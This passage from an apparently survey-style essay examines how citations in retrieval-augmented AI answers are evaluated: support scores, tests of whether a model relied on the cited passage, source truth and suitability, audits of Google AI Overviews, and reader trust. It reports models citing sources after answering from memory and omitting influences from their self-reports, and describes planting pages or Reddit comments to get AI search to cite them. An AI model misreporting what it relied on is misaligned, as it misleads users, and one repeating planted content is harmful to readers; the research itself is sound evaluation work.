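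If we add δx to every answer's quality and subtract δ from c, the two changes cancel and every predicted result stays the same. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether the judge is biased toward length or the longer answers really are better. In 48 sets of real judgments, increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold added no information about which explanation was right. Software can still print a "debiased" score, but that score depends on the assumption that quality and length are unrelated.

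One solution is to write the same content in a short and a long version and have the judge compare them. Quality is then equal by design, so any consistent preference measures the effect of length. Another is to collect trusted human labels and correct for length only if this improves agreement with them. Xu and colleagues tested this rule on 60 sets of answers. With at least 10 labelled pairs per test, the rule never applied the correction where length was a real sign of quality. But even with 40 labelled pairs, it applied the correction in only 59% of the tests where length was misleading.

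### What the calibration labels stand for

Every method that uses human labels treats them as the truth. If the annotators were too lenient, the correction raises the support rate to match their standard, and the interval around it can still be narrow and well calibrated. The guarantee for a conformal threshold set on such labels covers only what those annotators would have called unsupported.

The labels also determine what the guarantee covers. Goo and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the catch rate, not whether a conclusion is correct. To test this, they ran AttrScore on 843 items from PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions whose labels record whether a study's conclusion was yes or no. AttrScore's verdicts agreed with these labels at κ = 0.02, almost exactly what chance would produce. A passage can support a claim that a treatment failed just as well as a claim that it worked,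 so a good support checker should do poorly on this test. To bound the rate of wrong conclusions, a developer would need calibration cases in which people had judged whether the conclusions were correct.

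## Whether the model used the source it cites

The scores and guarantees described so far concern support. None of them tests reliance, which is whether the cited passage influenced what the model wrote. The finished answer alone is not enough to determine this, so researchers change the passages or the model's internal activity and check whether the output changes.

### A definition of reliance

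Wallat and colleagues defined a faithful citation in their 2024 preprint and refined the definition in the published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025). They call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the cited document and the document both supports the claim and had a causal effect on it. Only the causal condition concerns whether the model used the document. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees. Systems that search for citations only after finishing the answer cannot meet the causal condition.

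The definition provides no direct test, so Wallat and colleagues derived two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If the relevant information in the cited document changes, the model should write something different or reach the same statement from another source, such as a second document or its memory. If adding irrelevant documents leaves the answer unchanged, the citations should stay the same too. They tested only the second condition, because they thought the first required a better view of the model's internal process.

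### Planting words in the wrong passage

The experiment used Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The model received 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. One question asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

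The researchers planted words in three kinds of passage. Answers sometimes changed on the second run, so the researchers counted only cases in which the original words came back. The last column of the table shows the rates with all cases counted.

| Passage that received the words | Cases | Original words came back | Model cited the planted passage for them | Published rate | Rate over all cases |
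|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The well-known figure of "up to 57%" is therefore 273 out of 476. It measures how often a planted phrase attracted a citation in one model on one dataset, under the most favorable of three conditions. It does not measure how often that model ordinarily cites sources it didn't rely on, or how often other models do. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats it as a finding about "current attributed RAG systems".

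A positive result shows that Command-R+ will cite a passage because it contains the right words. It does not show that the answer came from memory, since the model may have taken "Carl Weathers" from the two passages it still cited. Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted passages could have supplied the answers. In the 57% condition, the model reproduced its statement in 21% of cases when given only the planted passage, and in 41% when given only the passages it originally cited. The researchers had expected almost none in the first case and more than 41% in the second. The 41% figure is a problem for any test that compares two runs, because it shows that answers can change even when the relevant evidence is still there.

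Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and found much lower rates: 14.0% on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia datasets, and 2.9% on a set of web passages. They used a smaller model and kept cases in which the planted words did not reappear. They also required exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage had to replace the original citation, whereas Command-R+ could add another. Any of these differences could have lowered the rate. Other teams had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points.

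Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for their positive results. The prompt told the model to use only the passages, and the planted words were in the passage it cited, so the model may just have been following instructions. They did not check any cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

### Removing a passage

Another test removes a passage and asks the question again. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a version with four steps:

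1. The model answers a question from ten passages and cites up to two.
2. The program removes one passage and generates a new answer. The model always picks the most probable next word, which keeps random choice out of the comparison.
3. The program calculates φ = 0.8·Δa + 0.2·Δc. Here Δa is one minus the Jaccard overlap between the words of the two answers, and Δc is the same measure for their sets of citations.
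4. After doing this for every passage, the program compares each φ with a threshold, normally the median of the ten scores.

A cited passage counts as "used" if it reaches the threshold and as a "hallucinated citation" if it doesn't. An uncited passage that reaches the threshold counts as influential.

If the model was confident, a changed answer proves that the passage had an effect. Suppose the model gave its chosen word a probability of 0.9 at the point where the two answers first differ. Without the passage it chose another word, so the original word's probability was at most 0.5, and removing the passage lowered it by at least 0.4. An unchanged answer proves much less, because if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still picks the same word and the test misses the effect. Even when the passage has an effect, it may change only the wording of the answer and not the claim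 that carries the citation.

Faizan and Alharthi report the results of the removal test for a single question, which asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two articles. The test labelled one citation "used" and the other "hallucinated", and classed seven of the eight uncited passages as influential. The researchers suggest that passages about other American filmmakers stabilized the answer.

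A simpler explanation seems to be that the small model (3 billion parameters) rewords its answer whenever its input changes. The average φ was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so removing almost any passage changed almost every word. Even the "hallucinated" citation must have scored at least 0.65, and it fell short only because the threshold is relative. The main evaluation covered 7,405 questions but left out the removal test, which needs 11 runs per question.

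A sounder version, which *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes, is to generate several answers with and without the passage and compare how often the claim appears. But this does not help when two passages contain the same fact. Suppose the employee's search also returns an email that repeats the ten-day rule from P2. Removing only one of the two sources leaves the answer unchanged, so each appears to have no influence, even if the model would have failed with both removed.

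*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that such overlap is common because documents retrieved for the same query tend to share content. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark whose makers located the evidence for each answer by hiding parts of a page one at a time and discarded ambiguous cases. They kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once, but only 37% of those whose fact also appeared elsewhere.

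Removing several passages at once helps show whether the model used them. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tested questions that combine facts from two passages and found that removing both did far more damage than removing either one. *ContextCite* (2024) removes many random combinations of sentences and estimates each sentence's contribution from the results. But nobody can remove the model's memory, which acts like another copy of the fact. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training will answer "Berlin" without the document, even if it used the document when it was available.

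### Altering a passage

An altered fact has no copy in the model's memory or in the other passages, so if P2 is changed to say twelve days, and the model answers "twelve" and cites P2, it almost certainly took the number from P2. This is the clearest positive result these tests can give, but it applies only to the altered passage. The model probably relied on the original P2 as well, because it could not know a private company rule from training. But if the document about Germany is changed to say Bonn and the model follows it, the model may still have used its memory when the document said Berlin.

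A negative result is harder to interpret. The model may reject "Bonn" because it conflicts with what the model learned in training, or it may take "Berlin" from another passage. Unrelated wording in the prompt can also affect the result. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) measured how strongly signs of authority affected a model's choice of source. Adding redundant statements that left the facts and possible answers unchanged reduced the effect from 0.45 to 0.12 for questions about countries and from 0.49 to 0.07 for questions about states. A test with only one version of the prompt could therefore be misleading.

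*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests models on 225 facts whose values changed in the real world after the models' training ended. The facts come from areas such as finance, sport and US drug regulation. The paper counts a citation as unfaithful if the cited page contradicts the value in the answer, and it measures the normal error rate on facts that did not change. A contradiction shows that the model either did not take the value from the page or misread it.

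### Tracing the citation inside the network

*How Do LLMs Cite?* looks for the parts of a model that produce the citation marker. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a one-sentence document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and asked for Uganda's capital. They then replaced the document with an irrelevant sentence of the same structure and repeated the question. They chose examples in which the model cited the relevant document but not the irrelevant one.

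Next, they copied small pieces of the network's internal activity from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. After each copy, they measured the model's preference for an opening citation bracket over a full stop. A score of 1 means the copied piece accounts for the whole difference between the two runs, and 0 means it accounts for none.

The tracing showed that the network connects "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activity at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. Many parts of the middle layers then contribute to the citation. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citing behavior, but restoring any single part typically recovered only 10 to 30%.

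The researchers conclude that the model cites largely by matching names, and that its internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences on the citation marker. One would expect that representation to be a main influence if the model cited sources because it relied on them. The evidence is not entirely clear, because the researchers also found that signals from earlier layers come together at the end of the answer. In a separate test, strengthening the identified parts of the model by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct, so the marker can change while the answer stays the same.

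These results show what causes the marker in one small model, mostly with one short document. They do not show where the answer came from, because the researchers did not trace how the model produced it. Llama's marker may depend on matching names even when its answer comes from the document. Intervening in the network still gives stronger evidence than finding that it contains information about a source. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, researchers could read a signal of authority across different kinds of questions, but a signal taken from one kind had little effect on the model's choices in the other.

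### Training models to report what they relied on

A model could also state what it relied on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested such statements by removing information and checking whether the answer changed. Each question came with information that suggested an answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. The model answered once with the information and four times without it. The researchers counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave a different answer with it, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. They excluded the remaining cases.

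The model also had to end its answer with a line naming what it had relied on. The omission rate is the share of influential pieces that this line leaves out, and the false-attribution rate is the share of non-influential pieces that it includes. Balanced accuracy is one minus the average of the two rates, and the chance level is again 0.50. The table shows results for user suggestions on 1,708 questions.

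| Model | Omission rate | False-attribution rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 94% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 32% | 10% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 44% | 19% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 26% | 12% | 0.81 |

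GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eleven frontier models tested. The training method, CREDIT, needs no human labels because it uses the model's own answers and corrects only the final line to match the removal test. When the corrections were shuffled among the examples, accuracy stayed at chance, which means the model trained with unshuffled corrections had learned more than the format. Teaching Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influence in its reasoning raised balanced accuracy in the reasoning to 0.74, but balanced accuracy in the final answer, the part users see, stayed at 0.50.

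These figures concern suggestions, and there is less evidence on retrieved passages. Training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on passages from another benchmark that argued for wrong answers, and from 0.64 to 0.75 with two conflicting pieces of information. Training on user suggestions alone lowered accuracy on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, so it matters that training covers different kinds of information.

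Like other removal tests, the labels count a passage as non-influential if it reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, so "relied on: none" does not prove that the model ignored the passage. Under this standard, citing a document that fully supports "Berlin" is an error if the model would have answered "Berlin" without it.

### Does reliance matter to the reader?

Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Either option lowers citation recall, because the reader gets no document to check. Showing where the answer came from therefore conflicts with giving readers a way to check it, and which matters more depends on what readers need citations for.

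Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that confirm an output from sources that caused it. Someone who only wants to know whether a claim has backing needs confirmation. Whether the document supports the claim doesn't depend on which model wrote it or why, so the reader can check without knowing anything about the model. Similarly, a doctor who knows a dose by heart might look up a reference for a colleague. If the model would have given the same answer without the document, its answer can even add some independent evidence, unless it learned the fact from that document.

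Citing afterwards can also work well. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found that this approach covered more statements with competitive accuracy, while citing during writing favored precision. Retrieval was the main influence on quality under both methods, which may explain why Gao and colleagues found much worse results for citations added afterwards. Khan and Bhuyan's Joker example does not count against citing afterwards either. A plot summary with four stray words at the end does not support the claim about Heath Ledger, so an ordinary support check should reject the citation.

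Whether a model relied on its source matters because the model may have chosen the source to match an answer it already had. Suppose a model learned an outdated drug dose in training, and the search returns an old leaflet with that dose and two newer ones with a lower dose. If the model selects sources that match what it learned, it will cite the old leaflet. The citation will get a perfect support score because the leaflet states the dose, but a reader who opens it won't learn that the two newer leaflets disagree.

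Reliance also matters when the model's memory and the source differ. On questions where they usually agree, a system that ignores its documents can have an excellent citation record. When a fact changes, the same system may give the old value next to a link to the new page, and the answer will look as well sourced as before. A reader who opens the page will notice the error, but a good record makes readers less likely to open it. Reliance matters to developers too because, as Worledge and colleagues point out, confirming sources do little to explain why a model made an error or how to correct it.

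The argument about selective evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can rely on the old leaflet and still ignore the newer ones. Checking the answer for contradictions with all the retrieved passages would address that problem more directly than a reliance test. The argument about changed facts is harder to answer, because support scores from questions the model could answer from memory cannot show how it will behave when its memory is wrong. Developers can measure this by scoring citations separately on facts that have changed since training or that the developers have altered, even if they cannot tell how the model produced each answer.

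## Whether the cited source is true, current and suited to the question

A model can rely on a passage and report it exactly, yet still give a wrong answer because the passage is wrong. Answer B, about carrying over leave, was correct while the 2024 handbook was in force. It became wrong when the 2026 handbook took effect, but its scores remained perfect.

These calculations don't check whether the passage is true. A better checker would only confirm more reliably that B agrees with the old handbook. If the model uses its memory to correct an error in the passage, the correction counts as unsupported, so the score can fall when the answer improves.

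### How a source can mislead

An out-of-date page often gives no sign of its age. P1, for example, reads just as it did when it was the rule. Other pages were wrong from the start, and some contradict each other. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examined the AI-written summaries above Google's search results and found that the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4% of the claims checked. In one case, *The Hollywood Reporter* dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to 2023 and Netflix dated it to 2024. An evaluator who opened only the Netflix page would find full support for 2024.

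Promotional text can enter answers through sites where anyone can post. According to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, researchers at Cornell University found that nearly a quarter of the citations from AI research agents pointed to such sites. In a simulation, they added a sentence praising a restaurant to a Reddit comment. The model then recommended the restaurant and linked to the comment. This citation would pass a support check because the comment does recommend the restaurant.

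People can also publish a page specifically to get AI systems to cite it. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and posted articles about it. Within seven days, eight of ten AI search services had cited the articles. A BBC journalist published a blog post of invented facts, and ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews repeated them as true, according to the OECD's incident entry *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). An answer that accurately summarizes a planted page can have a perfect support score.

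An invented concept is the easiest case because there are no genuine pages about it for the services to cite instead of the planted one. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that the other topics Liu, Hong and colleagues tried mostly failed to appear in the English-language services' answers. The team does not claim that anyone can reliably control these services' answers on any chosen subject.

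### Labelling support and truth separately

In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that labels separately whether the retrieved passages support each claim and whether the claim is true. Researchers can use it to count how often the two labels differ. Four small open models answered 76 questions, each with three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and a version of GPT-4o with web search assigned both labels. Student annotators then rechecked every claim that GPT-4o had labelled false or unverifiable.

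| Model | True | False | Supported | True but unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 91.0% | 5.8% | 37.3% | at least 53.7% |
| Falcon 3B | 91.4% | 6.0% | 38.2% | at least 53.2% |
| Llama 8B | 89.4% | 5.0% | 34.6% | at least 54.8% |
| Gemma 4B | 88.8% | 5.7% | 44.7% | at least 44.1% |

The last column is calculated from the totals. Even if all of Llama 3B's supported claims were true, they would account for only 37.3 of the 91.0 points, so the other 53.7 must be true claims without support. The share of claims that were supported but false, like those in answer B, could be from zero to 5.8%.

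These proportions are not typical of retrieval-augmented answers. The prompt told the models to take half their claims from the passages and half from their own knowledge, which guarantees many unsupported claims. The truth labels are also uncertain. GPT-4o's "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, and the students did not recheck them. If a tenth of them are wrong, about 8% of Llama 3B's claims are labelled true but are untrue or unverifiable, more than the 5.8% labelled false. The minimum share of true but unsupported claims would then drop to about 46%, which is still large.

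In the same project, Fadeeva and colleagues also tested whether a support score can pick out correct answers. They used a checker called AlignScore, which separated supported from unsupported claims in Llama 3B's long answers with an AUROC of 0.86. They then gave the model 1,000 short factual questions from each of four datasets with known answers. AlignScore separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.68, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

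Their own method, FRANQ, estimates truth by treating supported and unsupported claims differently:

P(true) = P(supported) · P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) · P(true | unsupported).

AlignScore supplies the probability of support. For short answers, the other two estimates come from how much several sampled answers vary. FRANQ's AUROC averaged 0.80 over the four datasets. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, averaged 0.79 without any support check, so knowing whether the passages supported an answer added little. Neither method would probably catch answer B if the search had returned only the old handbook. The model would probably give the same five-day limit every time, and both methods would treat that consistency as a sign of truth.

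### Is it the right kind of source?

Checking the truth of every cited page takes a lot of work, so some evaluators instead check whether it is the kind of source a careful person would use. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, built a dataset called CiteTrace to score citations on both this and whether the source supports the claim. They took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The subjects, such as medicine, law and home improvement, require expertise and attract companies with something to sell. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity answered all 11,200 questions within the same 15 days in spring 2026.

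The researchers downloaded the cited pages and ended up with 761,495 pairs of citing text and source content. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, classified the pairs, and each pair was then scored from 1 to 5 on three dimensions. Scores of 1 and 2 count as failures.

| Dimension | What counts as a failure | Citations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity (a graded form of support) | The page has no evidence for the text, or only tangential evidence | 30.6% |
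| Source suitability | This kind of publisher is not credible enough for the subject | 27.1% |
| Purpose | The page's aim conflicts with what the user wants, as when a promotional page answers a factual question | 5.1% |

The fidelity scale is lenient toward answers that reverse the source's claim or omit its caveats, giving them a 3, which is a passing score.

Suitability scores come from a fixed table of ten subjects and six kinds of publisher. A forum scores 5 for programming, where developers treat sites like Stack Overflow as authorities, and 1 for medicine. In medicine, law and finance, 38.3% of citations failed on suitability, compared with 21.1% in other subjects. The table uses the page's subject, not the question's, and doesn't account for the page's date or accuracy. It would give the 2024 and 2026 handbooks the same score because they have the same publisher and subject.

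Seo and colleagues describe a trade-off between suitability and fidelity, and no model did well on both. GPT-5 failed on suitability in only 8.0% of its citations but on fidelity in 42.3%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on suitability in 30.1% and on fidelity in 12.3%. Official institutions accounted for 41.8% of GPT-5's citations, while blogs and social media accounted for 31.8% of Claude Haiku's.

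The data do show this pattern, but they don't establish that better support requires worse sources. Models from the same company had similar profiles, so the ten models provide little more than five independent cases. Perplexity's reasoning model failed on fidelity in 18.0% of citations, compared with 34.1% for its standard model, while their suitability rates differed by less than two percentage points. GPT-5 also did better than GPT-5 mini on both fidelity and suitability.

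Part of the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Haiku may come from how the researchers extracted the text to check. OpenAI's models put markers inside the answer, so the researchers took two sentences around each one. Anthropic's interface returns the cited text as a separate block. A two-sentence window can include material the citation was not meant to cover, which would raise GPT-5's failure rate but not Claude Haiku's.

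**Do the failures go together?** If the three kinds of failure were independent, a citation would fail on all of them with probability

0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051 ≈ 0.42%.

The observed share of citations that failed on all three dimensions was also 0.42% (3,174 of 761,495). Seo and colleagues conclude that the dimensions fail independently, but a match for all three together does not prove that each pair is independent. They report that 22.2% of citations failed only on fidelity, 19.8% only on suitability and 2.2% only on purpose. These figures and the totals imply that about 6.6% failed on both fidelity and suitability, compared with 8.3% if the two were independent. Fidelity and purpose failed together slightly more often than independence predicts, which helps explain why the figure for all three still matches.

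So about 30% of the citations that passed on fidelity came from an unsuitable source, compared with about 22% of those that failed. Keeping only the citations that passed would therefore slightly raise the share from unsuitable sources. Only about half of all citations passed on both fidelity and source suitability.

All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, so the answer alone revealed little about the quality of their citations. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and had no fidelity failures, while the models from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs and had fidelity failures in 80 to 100% of their citations.

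These rates have several limits. GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed well with human annotators' on samples of 200 items for each classification, but any consistent bias in them would affect all the results. The researchers could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited web addresses. Forums blocked downloads most often, so the true rate of unsuitable sources is probably higher. Expert panels largely endorsed the suitability table, but a fixed table cannot distinguish a specialist's medical blog from a salesman's. The companies have since replaced the models tested, so the rankings apply only to spring 2026.

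### Audits of deployed search tools

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported an early test of this generation of tools, which is now mainly of historical interest. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Across 1,600 queries, the tools often guessed when they could not find the article, invented links, or cited copies on other sites. The test measured whether a tool could trace a text to its origin, which is a different task from finding support for a claim.

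Two larger audits from 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews. One, by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, is the source of news reports that about one claim in nine lacked support. They entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model extracted 98,020 checkable claims from these overviews and classified 11.0% as unsupported. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other on the remaining 1.4%.

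The true rate may be lower, because the researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some live information, such as weather forecasts, had also changed by the time the program downloaded the page.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had citations (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%), after correcting for the checker's errors. In the other audit, 94.8% of the claims in health overviews had support, but it included only 74 such overviews.

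Most of this gap probably comes from differences in method. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery accepted support from any page the overview cited, which makes their measure close to a faithfulness score. Agnoli and colleagues looked for support only in the pages attached to each statement, so a correct statement with a misplaced citation would fail. Their questions were longer and more medically demanding than trending searches. They also used a different checker, which was stricter than their human coders.

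The audits also seem to disagree about source quality because they compare the cited sources with different sets of search results. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, while all the ordinary results on the first page averaged 0.61. The cited sites scored slightly lower than the top three results alone. Agnoli and colleagues found that cited pages were slightly worse than the top five results on four of six criteria, including whether a page gave its dates. Google's overviews thus cite better sources than those at the bottom of the first page, but not better than those at the top.

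Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between support and accuracy in the overviews (a correlation of 0.01). They had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against checklists that physicians had written for each question. Overviews without citations scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with citations.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. Only 11% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for stating errors. The rest were for omissions, which a support score is not designed to detect. The checker could also score only three or four statements per overview, which made the scores noisy, and noise makes any real correlation look smaller. The result does show that a support score is a poor substitute for a physician's checklist. When physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that an overview should avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained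 such a claim.

### Is judging sources the job of the search step?

Defenders of support scores can answer that these criticisms fault the scores for not measuring something they were never meant to measure. The search step chooses the documents and the model writes from them, so each should have its own test. If one score covered both and it fell, a developer would not know which part to repair. CiteTrace gives this argument some backing. Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in suitability between models, while models from the same company differed little. Seo and colleagues think this reflects the companies' search systems, although they could not test those separately from the models.

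A support score is good evidence of truth when someone has vetted the documents. If an employer removes old handbooks from the collection, for example, an answer that the remaining handbook supports is very likely to be right. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* that researchers designed many citation measures for closed collections like this, while AI search draws on the open web. In their test of political questions, about 30% of citations led to sites where anyone who registers can publish. Official party websites made up 60 to 65% of citations in Japan but only 25 to 45% in the United States, and a party's website is a better source for its promises than for the results of those promises. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with a company in this field, but the difference between closed collections and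 the open web does not depend on their figures.

If the search step is responsible for source quality, a support score can't show that an answer is true until someone has checked the documents. A company that reports 95% citation accuracy for a web search product is reporting how well its answers match their sources, and it still has to show that those sources are right.

The model also chooses among the sources that the search returns. In the leave example, the search returned both handbooks, and the model that wrote answer B picked the old one. A test of the search would count it as a success because the current rule was among the results, and a support check would pass the answer. To catch the error, the developer would need another test that compares the cited passage with the other results to determine which one is in force.

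## What usefulness is and how it is measured

Whether an answer is useful depends on who is asking and why, so we can't judge usefulness from the answer and its sources alone. An answer can cite the right handbook and report it accurately without helping the employee who asked. Answer C, on the history of the leave policy, doesn't help someone with days to carry over, but it may be what a colleague in human resources needs for a report on how the policy has changed.

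### The parts of usefulness

For most questions, usefulness has five parts. One is relevance, whether the answer addresses the question. Another is coverage, the share of the necessary information that the answer contains. An answer that gave the ten-day limit and left out the deadline would be relevant, and P2 would support it, but the employee could miss 15 December and lose the days. Evaluators can score coverage automatically once someone has listed the points an answer needs.

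An answer also has to fit what the reader already knows. "Balances carry forward subject to line approval" may be accurate, but a new employee may not know who gives line approval, and a manager who wrote the rule would learn nothing from it, however it was worded.

Honest uncertainty means stating in the answer what the system could not establish. If the search returned both handbooks without dates, the most useful answer would probably point out that they conflict and refer the employee to human resources. Readers may not be this cautious on their own. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice answered more questions but were correct less often. Paying them for accuracy made them withhold answers slightly more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

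The last part of usefulness is the time it takes to check the answer, which is where citations help most directly. A reader can check a link to the exact sentence in P2 in seconds, but checking a link to the front page of a 90-page handbook may take longer than asking a colleague.

### Perceived and realised usefulness

Perceived usefulness is how helpful a reader says an answer is. Realised usefulness is how much the answer improves what the reader goes on to know, decide or do. Suppose the employee has eight unused days. After reading answer A, they ask the manager for approval and keep all eight. After reading answer B, they expect five days to carry over automatically, ask nobody and lose all eight. When reading the answers, the employee might well prefer B because it requires no action.

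In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them responses from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether each response contained information that helped them decide on their final answer.

When Theta gave no sources, adding an explanation to its answer raised the average rating by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong, but participants' accuracy improved only when it was right. For wrong answers, the rating rose from 2.91 to 5.32, while the share of participants who answered correctly fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. For right answers, the rating rose from 2.56 to 5.14, and the share who answered correctly rose from 67.2% to 78.2%.

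### Agreement ratings

The simplest way to measure usefulness is to ask readers how much they agree with a statement about the answer, or how much they trust it. Such ratings can rise when an answer has citations, even if the citations have nothing to do with it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and a program cut them to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations per answer. The citations normally came from a Google search for pages related to the answer, but 87 participants saw web addresses taken at random from other people's questions.

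Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a regression that controlled for age, education and other characteristics, citations raised trust by 0.39 points (standard error 0.09), and making them random lowered it by 0.27 (standard error 0.09). Answers with random citations were therefore trusted about 0.13 points more than answers with none.

The paper concludes that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence is thin. A difference of 0.13 is small on a ten-point scale, and the published regression does not test whether it differs from zero. The regression also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. If one person's ratings correlate at 0.3, the true standard errors are almost twice as large. After that correction, the benefit of having citations would probably remain statistically significant,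 but the penalty for random ones might not.

Participants could check a citation by hovering over its number to see the web address, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). People who checked reported less trust, and each extra point of trust was associated with 0.058 fewer checks. Participants chose when to check, and those who already doubted an answer had more reason to look, so this does not establish that checking lowers trust. Ding and colleagues had predicted that doubt would lead to checking. They also found no drop in trust on later questions after someone had looked at a random citation.

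Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Participants read Google's AI-written answers to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. They rated each answer on accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and said how willing they would be to share it with a friend. References raised trust and willingness to share, and Li and Aral detected no difference between the effects of valid and invalid references.

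However, the invalid version was only slightly worse. The researchers replaced one reference in seven of the nine answers and left the other two unchanged because their references were already false. A participant who opened a single link could easily have opened a good one. The result suggests that people overlook one bad reference among several, but an answer with only bad references might have fared worse.

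The five ratings agreed closely, with a Cronbach's alpha above 0.87 for every question. Researchers often report this statistic as evidence that a scale is reliable. It shows that the five items capture a single impression, but readers' impressions can still be wrong.

People can also give lower ratings to answers that are honest about uncertainty. In another part of the experiment, orange highlighting marked claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. Some answers also had green highlighting on well-supported statements. Both versions lowered trust and willingness to share. The lower trust may have been sensible, since the orange claims were in dispute, but a developer who tried to maximize these ratings would remove the highlighting.

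### Choices between two answers

Ratings are hard to compare between people, because one person's 6 may be another's 8. Asking people to choose between two answers avoids this problem. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected such choices on a public website between 18 March and 8 May 2025. A visitor typed a question, and two anonymous AI models, normally both with web search, answered side by side. The visitor could then vote for either answer, declare a tie or reject both. The dataset contains 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, and its 11,650 users came from 136 countries.

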